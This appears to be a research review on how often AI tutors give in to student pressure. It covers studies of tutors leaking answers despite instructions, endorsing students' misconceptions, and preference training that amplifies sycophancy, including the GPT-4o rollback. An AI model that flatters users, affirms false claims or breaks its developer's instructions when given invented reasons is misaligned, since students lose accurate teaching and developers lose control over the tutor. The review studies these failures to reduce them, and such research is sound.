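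## How often do AI tutors give in, and to what kinds of pressure?

Students can press an AI tutor in most of the ways they press a person, such as demanding the answer, saying they are about to fail, or insisting that their notes are right. Researchers' estimates of how often the tutor then gives in range from under 5% to over 80%. The range is wide because they tested very different models, applied different kinds of pressure, and defined giving in differently. Most of the figures come from simulated students, so they are better evidence of how tutors respond to pressure than of how often real students apply it.

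### Answer-giving

Zhao and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of how often AI tutors give away answers under different kinds of pressure. They told the tutors never to reveal the answer and warned them that the student would beg, pretend to be stuck and keep trying. They tested six tutors with six kinds of pressure, using 240 mathematics word problems divided equally among four levels of difficulty. They wrote the student's messages in advance, so the student kept pressing no matter what the tutor said.

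| How the simulated student pressed | Conversations in which the tutor revealed the answer (mean of six tutors) |
|---|---|
| Invented a reason why the answer was needed | 74% |
| Appealed to rapport or trust | 67% |
| Reframed the request to sound reasonable | 66% |
| Gave a wrong answer on purpose | 64% |
| Demanded the answer | 50% |
| Expressed distress or urgency | 47% |

Invented reasons also worked faster than distress. When the tutor revealed the answer, invented reasons took an average of 5.13 turns, compared with 9.70 for distress.

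These averages cover tutors that responded very differently to a plain demand. Four gave the answer in 58% to 80% of conversations, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 11% and Qwen2.5-32B in only 6%. Both are general-purpose models that anyone can download. Qwen2.5-32B's rate rose to 71% when the student invented a reason, so a developer who tested it only with plain demands would have thought it rarely gave in.

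The figures measure how often a tutor broke its instruction, which allowed no exceptions. They measure giving in only if breaking that instruction would have been bad teaching. A good tutor should listen to reasons, and a real student may have a good reason for wanting to see the answer. In this test, the students were simulated and had nothing to learn, and the reasons they gave were false.

Researchers had further trained three of the six models for tutoring, but these did no better than the other three. One of them, TutorRL-7B, revealed the answer in 75% of conversations, the same rate as Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model it was built from. The extra training did delay the answer, from an average of 5.5 turns to 7.8.

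Some of these tutors would also have revealed answers to a patient student, but Zhao and colleagues did not include one for comparison. The closest they came was a milder student, played by a language model that wrote its own messages. With this student, the three general-purpose tutors revealed the answer in 4% to 14% of conversations, and the three trained for tutoring did so in 17% to 40%. But the milder student often did not press for the answer. With the general-purpose tutors, it followed the hints and stated the answer itself in 61% to 75% of conversations, which left the tutor little chance to reveal anything. The true effect of pressure probably lies between the two sets of figures.

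Most of these models are small, and a much stronger one gave in far less often. Zhao and colleagues also built a more persistent simulated student, which got the answer from Qwen2.5-32B in 70% of conversations, from the larger Qwen2.5-72B in 80%, and from OpenAI's GPT-5 in under 5%. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The researchers tested GPT-5 only against this student, so we don't know which kinds of pressure work best on it.

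GPT-5 sometimes gave very generous hints. In one conversation, it told the student that the answer was a whole number in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11. Zhao and colleagues did not count this as a leak because the tutor had not stated the answer. But a student with at most three numbers to choose from can finish by guessing, so this looks like question-narrowing.

In programming, a tutor that keeps narrowing its questions can end up giving the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the tutor, the student got a complete working program in 75% of conversations that used the prewritten messages and in 88% of those with the more persistent student. The tutor often began with guiding questions, then outlined the program, wrote parts that might each have passed as a hint, and finally joined them together. Simple safeguards sharply reduced most of the leak rates in this study, but Qwen2.5-7B still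 often gave the answer away when the more persistent student pressed it.

Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, counts a tutor's reply as leaking if it gives the answer, gives the decisive calculation, or guides the student so tightly that they no longer work out the key step. With no safeguard in place, Google's Gemini 3.5 leaked in 181 of 599 replies (30%), according to a majority of three AI judges. At least one judge objected to 392 replies (65%). It is fairly easy to check whether a tutor has stated the answer, but the judges disagreed about when a hint had gone too far, even though all three were Gemini models.

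The older Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in only 19 of the same 599 cases by majority vote. It had a different tutoring instruction and no reference solution, which may explain much of the gap. A tutor that has the reference solution can check a student's work more reliably, as the Turkish experiment suggested, but it can also leak that solution.

### What persistence adds

A tutor that rarely gives in on any one turn may still give in often over a whole conversation. Suppose it yields with probability *p* each time the student presses, and that what happens on one turn has no effect on the next. The chance that it holds out for *n* turns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it gives in at some point is

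1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5%, a student who presses ten times would get the answer in about 40% of conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A test with a single request would measure a failure rate of only 5%. To keep the failure rate over ten turns down to 5%, the tutor could give in on only about one turn in 200.

The formula assumes that every conversation carries the same risk. If a tutor instead gave in on the first request for 5% of problems and never for the others, a single request would still succeed 5% of the time, but nine more requests would not change the outcome. The ten-turn figure would then be 5%, not 40%.

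The formula fails for SocraticLM, another tutor that Zhao and colleagues tested. It revealed the answer in 64% of conversations, after 2.3 turns on average. A constant risk would have to be about 43% per turn to produce leaks that early, and fewer than one conversation in a hundred would then go ten turns without a leak. In fact, 36% ended without one, and the conversations could run past ten turns. SocraticLM must have revealed the answer almost immediately in some conversations and withheld it throughout others, perhaps because of the problem or the kind of pressure.

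The risk of giving in can also change as a conversation goes on. Every hint leaves less of the problem to solve, so a tutor that keeps helping gets closer to giving away the answer, even if no single hint reveals it. A student may also find out which approach works and repeat it. On the other hand, a model's earlier refusals stay in the conversation and may make another refusal more likely. Real students also eventually stop pressing, because they solve the problem, give up or go elsewhere.

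*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each conversation began with an ordinary problem, and the student then steered the tutor step by step towards something a tutor should not do. The headline result is that "pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% on single questions to 77.8% in conversations.

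That result comes from one of the eleven categories of harm they measured, which covers students trusting the AI too much, depending on it or becoming emotionally attached to it. It does not show a rise in answer-giving. Averaged over all eleven categories, failures rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. Failures in one category fell steeply because the tutors made far fewer factual errors in the conversations.

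The closest category to answer-giving covers tutors that let students skip the thinking or hand over their assignments. OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-5-mini, failed much more often when the improper request came gradually in conversation than when it came in a single question. Its failure rate rose from 16% to 76% in physics, from 26% to 81% in chemistry and from 50% to 90% in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B did worse on single questions, failing on 67% to 81% of them, but its failure rate changed much less in conversation and fell in chemistry.

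However, the single questions and the conversations used different material. Hazra and colleagues designed the conversations to escalate, then used a model to keep only those that were risky enough. The comparison suggests that gradual pressure is more effective than a single request, but it can't show that the length of a conversation alone makes a tutor more likely to give in.

Their standard for failure is also strict. In one of their examples, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, and the tutor fails by saying that x is 5 and showing the working. If the student had made a real attempt, this might do little harm, since students in the Chattanooga trial learned nearly as much from a worked solution after a mistake as from a guided conversation. Rates were lower in a separate count of replies to single questions. Qwen2.5-72B gave away the answer in 37.9% of its chemistry replies,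 and the most cautious models did so in 14% to 16%.

Newer models also do somewhat worse in longer conversations, though not necessarily because of pressure. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored how well 15 assistants met the needs of simulated students with different preferences about help. Across 17,600 conversations, the average score was 84.9 out of 100 when the tutor replied twice and 71.0 when it replied five or more times. But conversations often run long because the problem is hard or the student is lost. Among conversations that reached correct mathematics, the adjusted difference was only 2.9 points.

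### False agreement

An AI tutor can also give in by accepting a student's mistake. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) built a test called EduFrameTrap from 360 misconceptions in six subjects, including mathematics, economics and biology. In each conversation, the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses the tutor to agree, and the tutor replies again. Only the last reply is scored, and the tutor fails if it endorses the misconception or substantially blurs the correction.

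The student presses in one of three ways. They may defend a beginner's mistake with advanced terms that are valid elsewhere, such as relativity in a question about elementary mechanics. They may appeal to an authority, such as class notes or a teacher, or plead not to be told they are wrong, as the invented algebra student did with "Please say it's right." Kasneci and Kasneci combined each kind of pressure with three levels of student confidence. They used some misconceptions to refine the method and tested two models on the other 252, collecting 4,529 usable replies.

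| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced terms from another context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude gave in equally often, but they were more vulnerable to different kinds of pressure. GPT-5.2 was about twice as likely as Claude to give a false "yes" to a student who wanted reassurance, while Claude was more likely to give one to a student who used impressive vocabulary. These gaps are too large to be chance, since the figure for each kind of pressure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points. The gap between the models on appeals to authority could be chance.

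GPT-5.2 gave in to pleas and appeals to authority 16% to 20% of the time, however confident the student sounded. Claude gave in to advanced terms most often when students sounded least confident (27.0%, against 12.3% and 14.3% at the two higher levels of confidence). Rates also varied by subject. Claude gave in to advanced terms in 30.2% of chemistry conversations, and GPT-5.2 gave in to pleas in 28.6% of economics conversations, though each of these two figures is based on only 126 replies.

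The test has no version in which the student stays confused but doesn't press, and the researchers did not score the tutor's first reply. A tutor that was already wrong before the student pressed would therefore count as giving in. The differences between the three kinds of pressure are more informative than the overall 14%, because the same misconceptions appear under each.

### Who decides that a tutor gave in

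Scoring is a bigger problem. Kasneci and Kasneci used the same two AI models as tutors and as judges. As a judge, GPT-5.2 flagged 120 of the 4,529 replies, and Claude flagged 634. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own 2,263 replies, but it was also lenient with Claude's, so favouring itself can't be the whole explanation. It seems to have had a much higher threshold for calling a reply a retreat than Claude did.

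The judges disagreed about 530 replies. The two researchers reviewed all of them and ruled that the tutor had given in in 520. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and overturned the verdict on 10. Readers can use these counts to work out how much the overall rate depends on who is judging.

| Who decides | Replies counted as giving in |
|---|---|
| Both AI judges agree | about 2.5% |
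| GPT-5.2 alone | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 14.0% |
| Published rate, after the researchers' rulings | 14.1% |
| The same, if all agreed passes were wrong as often as those checked | about 23% |

The last row is a rough estimate, because with a sample of 98, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 29%. Even so, the same replies can support a claim that these tutors almost never give in or that they give in nearly a quarter of the time.

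The disputed replies mix reassurance, hedging and correction. A tutor might say that it can see why the notes put it that way, and that the idea holds in some settings, before giving the standard account. Readers can disagree about whether this is tactful or leaves the student free to keep the mistake. Researchers who studied human tutors had the same difficulty interpreting "uh-huh" and "right". Kasneci and Kasneci argue in the same paper that retreating from a correction is a safety failure, so judges with no stake in that argument might have accepted more of the replies. But their reading is reasonable for teaching, because a student needs to leave knowing that the answer was wrong.

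Tests that require less interpretation would help. *Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, partly meets this need by checking whether a model changes its answer. It tested eleven models on simulated conversations about school mathematics, using both real and made-up student reasoning. After a model gave the right answer, the student objected and suggested a wrong one. Models were especially likely to switch when the student appealed to an authority, and least likely when they offered reasoning.

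The weak effect of reasoning fits GPT-5.2's results on EduFrameTrap better than Claude's. But the two kinds of objection differ somewhat. A student's faulty working in school mathematics contains an error that a capable model can find, whereas the advanced terms in EduFrameTrap are correct in some other context, and the tutor has to notice that they don't apply.

The thesis also found models making the opposite mistake. When students expressed doubt about correct reasoning, models often agreed with their doubts and diagnosed a misconception that wasn't there. This would harm careful, underconfident students most, and a test with only wrong answers would not detect it.

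AI tutors sometimes give in even when the student hasn't objected. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. In some versions the student asked only for the right answer. In others the student also asked whether it was a particular option, or said they were choosing between two. Mentioning an option in these ways puts very mild pressure on the tutor, and many teachers would welcome it as a sign of thought.

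When a student mentioned a wrong option, the models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points, and when the student mentioned the right one, it rose by about as much. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, switched to the student's option 18.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o. The five models switched to options the student had not mentioned only 1.7% to 2.8% of the time, so most of the change came from following the student. GPT-4.1 was newer and generally more capable than GPT-4o, but it switched to the student's option slightly more often (6.2%).

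Arvin points out that this is unfair to weaker students, because a student with the right idea gets a more accurate tutor than a student with the wrong one, who needs it more. The models had no instruction to tutor and could answer only with a letter, so they could not discuss the student's suggestion. They are also old now. The study is better evidence that a casual remark can sway a model than of how often current tutors are swayed.

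### Real students

Simulated students can differ a good deal from real ones. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025) found that simulated students gave more simplistic answers than human students and refused to respond more often. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) caution in *EduFair-Bench* that simulated students are also known to differ in the errors they make, how persistent they are and how they seek help. A program can keep pressing for twenty turns, when a real student might get bored and stop. But a real student may have learned over a term how the tutor tends to respond, or may be upset in a way that a prewritten message doesn't convey.

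The largest record of real students comes from a cybersecurity course at an American university in spring 2025. Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, analysed 142,526 messages that 309 students sent to a tutor running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tutor could see the student's latest file and recent commands, and had instructions to guide students with questions. Students had an incentive to get solutions from it because the challenges they were working on made up 80% of their grade.

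Only 3.5% of the messages asked outright for the solution, but that comes to about 5,000 requests, or 16 per student over the term. At least one such request appeared in 25.8% of conversations that began with a confused student sending code and error messages, compared with 11.8% of those that began with a focused question. Only 10.9% of the first group of conversations and 1.8% of the second contained more than one request, so the ten turns of pressure in the calculation above are far from typical.

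Tompkins and colleagues also examined a sample of 379 conversations and found that the tutor's last reply gave a solution in 14.5% of them. This is one of the few rates from real coursework, but it doesn't separate students who had pressed for a solution from those who hadn't, or from those who had worked most of it out and needed the last piece. The researchers also didn't give the tutor the solutions, to discourage students from trying to extract them. The tutor might have given more away if it had had them.

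Requests for finished work were more prominent in an introductory programming course. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) sorted students' messages by purpose and counted 47 requests to write code, although the tutor was not supposed to supply solutions. Requests to explain a concept were the largest group, at 61. Not all of the code requests were attempts to pressure the tutor, since a student may ask for code without knowing that it isn't allowed.

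*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a tutor with 131 adults, each of whom used all three while solving Python problems. All the versions ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. One wrote whatever the learner asked for, one only asked questions, and one adjusted its help using a form of Wood's contingent rule. The first produced the full program in 59.5% of sessions, the question-only version in 16.0%, and the version that adjusted its help in 6.1%.

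The last two figures reflect a rule that Hou and colleagues built into both versions. The tutor conceded when a learner said they were giving up, or after a set number of rounds of help, with one round fewer if the learner showed distress. These rates therefore show how often learners reached the point where the designers thought holding out would no longer help them, rather than how often the model failed to hold out. The first figure means that in about 40% of sessions, learners finished without getting a complete program, even though that tutor would have written one as soon as they asked.

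## Do AI tutors give in for the same reasons as people?

A human tutor and an AI tutor might both tell the hypothetical algebra student "Yes, you're getting there" for different reasons, and the reason affects which remedy will work. For example, a shorter queue of students helps a human tutor who gave in because they were rushing, but it doesn't help a model.

To find out whether people and models give in for the same reason, researchers need to change one thing and see whether the tutor gives in more or less often. They can vary the pressure, as in the test for giving in. With AI, they can also vary the tutor's training, because a developer can train two copies of a model that differ in one respect and send both the same messages. Researchers can't run this comparison on people, since it would mean raising the same person twice, once with a wish to be liked and once without.

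Such experiments can show that people and models respond to the same trigger, but not that a model feels sympathy or embarrassment. Many of them tested general-purpose chatbots, so their results may not apply to tutors.

### Time without a queue

Long queues stressed human programming tutors, but an AI tutor has no queue and doesn't get tired. A long conversation, the student's own deadline or the provider's costs might still have a similar effect.

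A long conversation alone does not seem to make AI models give in more. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages in which a user made a doubtful claim. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In one version, a 32,000-token conversation (roughly 24,000 words) about unrelated mathematics, science and coding came before the message. This lowered the rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.45 percentage points, whereas a tired person would probably have done worse.

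Repeated objections have a clearer effect, at least on small models. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, had models defend an assigned position against a user who kept sending the same message of disagreement, with no argument. In conversations where the model began by defending its position, Qwen2.5-7B still held it after the first objection only 14.5% of the time, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B always did. The small model usually gave in after one objection, so this doesn't look like gradual exhaustion either.

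There is less evidence about how students' deadlines affect AI tutors. Zhao and colleagues put urgency and distress in the same category, so their results can't show what a deadline does by itself.

A provider's costs could affect an AI tutor much as a department's wish for short queues affects a human one. Every reply costs money to generate, so a provider that trained its tutor to keep sessions short might end up rewarding it for giving answers. None of the studies described here tested this directly. Zhao and colleagues did test making tutors write out their reasoning before each reply, and with the prewritten student messages, Qwen2.5-32B's answer leakage fell from 46% to 2%. Writing the reasoning takes time and money, so a developer who left it out to save either could get a tutor that gives more answers. But the reasoning step also encouraged the tutor to plan how to guide the student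 without revealing the answer, and that reminder may have helped more than the extra text.

### When the student is upset

Two results on distress seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that distress and urgency were the least effective of six ways to get an answer out of a tutor. But when Kasneci and Kasneci tested false agreement, GPT-5.2 gave in most often to students who pleaded not to be told they were wrong.

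One explanation is that the two students want different things. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a student who is "losing [their] mind" says they can't improve without the answer. A tutor can sympathise with this student and still offer only a hint. The student who pleads not to be told they are wrong is asking the tutor to agree with something false, so comforting them without giving in is much harder. A model that readily offers comfort could therefore do well with the first student and badly with the second.

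Zhao and colleagues also used mostly small models and let the student press for many turns, while Kasneci and Kasneci used two much stronger models and a single plea. Although distress was the least effective pressure on Zhao and colleagues' tutors, it still worked more often on them than pleas did on GPT-5.2. Pleas were the least effective pressure on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so not all models share GPT-5.2's weakness. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the same model both kinds of plea about the same problem.

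Some of the softening may be good teaching. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge the argument that a blunt correction can make some learners less willing to continue, but respond that their test allows any degree of gentleness as long as the correction stays clear.

Distress can even make a model more honest. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions from ten existing tests and gave them to two small models, each in three versions. With these remarks, all six versions did 5 to 24 percentage points better on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. They also agreed with users slightly less often, but the largest improvement was from resisting 5.5% of the time to 13.3%, so these models still went along with the user in most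 cases.

The emotional remarks did harm medical reasoning in five of the six versions. The original Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. A tutor that responded this way to a student who felt stupid about algebra would be failing to teach, though not by giving in.

### How preference training can reward agreement

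A human tutor who wants to be liked may avoid telling a student that an answer is wrong. A model can learn to do the same without any such wish, because preference training can reward agreement. The usual process has four steps:

1. The developer trains a model on a large amount of text and then on examples of good replies.
2. People read two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
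3. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score.
4. The first model writes new replies and the preference model scores them. The developer then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

In the standard formula for the third step, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

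1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Suppose a student writes 2x + 3 = 14 and asks whether it is right. One reply agrees and the other corrects the mistake, and people choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. The agreeing reply then scores about 0.2 higher, which is ln(0.55/0.45).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated the effect of such a gap in the fourth step. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies have one score and all corrections another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βg), where *g* is the gap in scores and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If the model agreed with the mistake 20% of the time before training, a gap of 0.2 has the following effect.

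| Strength of training (β) | Replies that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

A slight preference among the raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. The same process can also reduce sycophancy. If the raters had chosen the correction 55% of the time, training at a strength of 10 would have reduced agreement to about 3%.

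Because replies vary in quality, agreement can increase even if corrections score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues show that this can happen when a few agreeing replies score extremely well, as an eloquent defence of the student's mistake might. But if a model almost never agrees with the mistake before training, there is little agreement for training to amplify. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the gap in scores predicted whether agreement would rise or fall.

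### What people and automated judges reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the main early evidence that people reward agreement. They tested five assistants of the time, and all were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To look for a cause, they analysed 15,000 pairs of replies in which people had marked the one they preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, though no single feature changed the odds much. People also favoured truthful replies.

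Sharma and colleagues then examined the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the mistake. The model scored the agreeing reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked the most convincing agreeing replies from thousands of attempts.

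Claude 2 was already sycophantic before the final stage of its training, so preference training was not the only source of the problem. During that stage, it became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, but not all other measures of sycophancy got worse.

Hong and colleagues compared models before and after developers had trained them to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Their results were mixed, although they conclude that this training makes sycophancy worse. After the training, five of the six models gave way sooner when users defended a stereotype, but four of the six held out longer when users defended a false assumption, which is closer to a student's misconception.

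More recent research also suggests that human preferences explain less than many people thought. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices and found that people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For false claims, the results depended heavily on who was judging. When those claims were about morality or relationships, users of a public chatbot-ranking site favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters recruited across five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

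Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an automated judge rather than these choices. They had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views. For each value, they trained one copy of the model with a guide that favoured the value and another with a guide that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites.

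This is close to the ideal experiment, because only the scoring guide changed. The gap also grew steadily during training, as Shapira and colleagues' account predicts. But the effect was small, and the researchers had chosen values because they were likely to cause trouble. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because its responses were too focused on pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

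The users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update anyway. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A provider's targets can therefore affect a conversation even though the model has no information about them. If users like agreement and a company keeps the version they rate most highly, it will tend to keep one that agrees with them. Ratings from students would have the same weakness, since the Turkish students who used GPT Base didn't notice they had learned less. But we can't tell from the rollback how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

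OpenAI also noticed that stored memories of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

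The models agreed more with users they had information about. This doesn't fit human politeness very well, since Brown and Levinson's theory predicts more tact between strangers. The models may have been fitting their replies to the users' profiles instead.

### Training a model to be warm

A more direct way to test the wish to be liked is to make a model friendlier and see whether it becomes less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

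| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A remark about how much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |

The result for sadness is similar to what people worry about with human tutors, that they go easy on upset students. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and neither did remarks about the stakes. The result for stakes is weak evidence that a student's deadline would not matter much.

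The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics problems, so they had not lost the ability to reason. But those problems included no sad remarks or mistaken beliefs, and a tutor has to deal with both. Simply instructing three of the models to be warm, as developers do with many AI tutors, produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors.

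Shi and colleagues dispute this. They trained three small models on a larger set of ChatGPT conversations, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. On a test of common falsehoods, the models trained on the original replies lost 9, 9 and 3 percentage points, and those trained on the warm rewrites lost 9, 6 and 2. Warmth can't explain the losses in the first group, because those models weren't trained on the warm rewrites. Shi and colleagues argue that the training weakened the models' existing abilities because the conversations were too different from the test questions.

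Both results could be right. Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold training only on larger models, and found that their smallest model lost some general knowledge. Small models may get worse after almost any extra training, while larger ones get worse mainly after training in warmth. General damage from extra training also does not readily explain why sadness led to more errors.

Shi and colleagues' other results don't fully rule out warmth as a cause of giving in either. When they used training examples closer to the tests, the warm versions of all three models became less honest under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 percentage points. With a tone suited to each task, honesty fell by 8 points, rose by 20 and fell by 6. The honesty test had only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

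The warm models learned by imitating replies, without being rewarded for pleasing a rater. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people's writing may contain many situations in which warmth and honesty conflict. A model that learned to sound warm from such writing might also have learned to soften the truth. This would link it to human tutors, since it would have picked up a human habit, but nobody has tested this explanation.

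### Requests and instructions

AI tutors sometimes give away answers for reasons that aren't social. Most people who ask a chatbot a question want the answer, and developers train models to provide it. A student who types "What is x?" sends the same message as someone who only wants to know. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a tutor based on ChatGPT gave away solutions in 66% of interactions. The over-scaffolding that Zhang and colleagues recorded also happened without any pleading. Novice human tutors have a similar habit of explaining, but they can usually tell a lesson from an ordinary question, while a model may have to rely on its instructions alone.

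A developer may instruct the model to withhold an answer that the student asks for. Both the instruction and the request reach the model as text, and the model has to have learned which takes priority. Human tutors have rules too, as the San Diego tutors did, but they are unlikely to mistake a student's request for an instruction from their employer.

Such a conflict could explain why students got more answers by inventing reasons than by expressing distress. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the student claims that withholding the answer increases uncertainty by 18%. The made-up statistic gives the model a reason to treat this case as an exception to the rule, whereas a student who says only that they are upset gives it no such reason.

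Zhao and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low leakage to better instruction-following. If they are right, a tutor can become much better at withholding answers while remaining just as sycophantic. But GPT-5 differs from the other models in many ways, so the comparison can't show that instruction-following is the cause. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same student messages and varying only how firmly the developer's instruction forbids giving the answer.

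Appeals to class notes involve a similar conflict, because they may give the tutor useful information as well as put pressure on it. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher's notation or way of presenting a topic. The tutor can ask to see the notes before deciding whether to defer.

### Human reasons and their AI counterparts

The table includes habit because it is the main rival to pressure as an explanation.

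| Why a human tutor may do it | Closest AI counterpart | Strength of the evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other students are waiting | A provider that wants short, cheap sessions | None: the studies here did not vary cost |
| The tutor is tired after a long session | A long conversation | Against length alone: a long neutral conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Repeated objections did sway some small models |
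| The student has a deadline | The same deadline, mentioned in the chat | Weak: Zhao and colleagues did not separate urgency from distress, and remarks about the stakes had no added effect on warm models |
| The student is upset | Sad or pleading messages | Mixed: sadness increased errors in warm models, but emotional remarks made some small models more honest |
| The tutor wants to be liked | Training that rewards replies people like, or that makes a model warm | Fairly strong that such training can increase agreement; weak on how much it does so in real tutors |
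| The tutor is in the habit of explaining | A default of answering what the user asks | Moderate: models often help too much without pressure, but few studies compare the same tutor with and without it |

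## What has helped human tutors hold back the answer?

The programming tutors in San Diego gave students the solution in more than 60% of recorded sessions, although their department had taught them not to. Krause-Levy and colleagues report that all new tutors took a course during their first term in the job, with an hour of class and five hours of work a week. The instructors covered good and bad ways of dealing with students and taught tutors not to tell a student exactly what to type. Tutors still dictated what to type in 13 of the 82 sessions from the beginners' course.

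Nobody compared these tutors with untrained ones, so the course may have kept them from giving even more answers. Most of them had also probably taken it several terms earlier. But if the course did help, most of the problem remained.

A training practice should change what tutors do, and that change should help students learn more. A practice can achieve one without the other, and few studies measure both.

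### Why knowing the rule may not be enough

Tutors can know what to do and still not do it. Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, studied 86 undergraduates who were paid to tutor younger students in mathematics online. Before any instruction, the tutors averaged 95% on a test of how to guide a student's thinking with questions, and 92% on how to prompt a student to explain. In real sessions from the same period, an AI judge rated their use of six skills effective only 65.5% of the time. The scores come from different kinds of test, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with tutors recognising a good response on paper and not always being able to produce it with a student waiting.

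A rule against giving answers also leaves tutors to work out what to say instead. A programming tutor who isn't allowed to say which symbol to change has to think of a useful question about code they may have only just understood. If they can't think of one, they have to either sit in awkward silence or give the answer. Sometimes breaking the rule is sensible, such as to point out a missing bracket, but the rule doesn't help the tutor decide how much more to reveal.

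*Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) cites a 1982 review that found no significant relationship between how much training tutors had received and how much their students learned. But tutors in formal programmes typically had six hours of training at most, and most of it covered matters other than teaching, such as sensitivity to cultural differences. The review is therefore weak evidence about training that gives tutors something to offer instead of the answer.

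### Prompts in place of explanations

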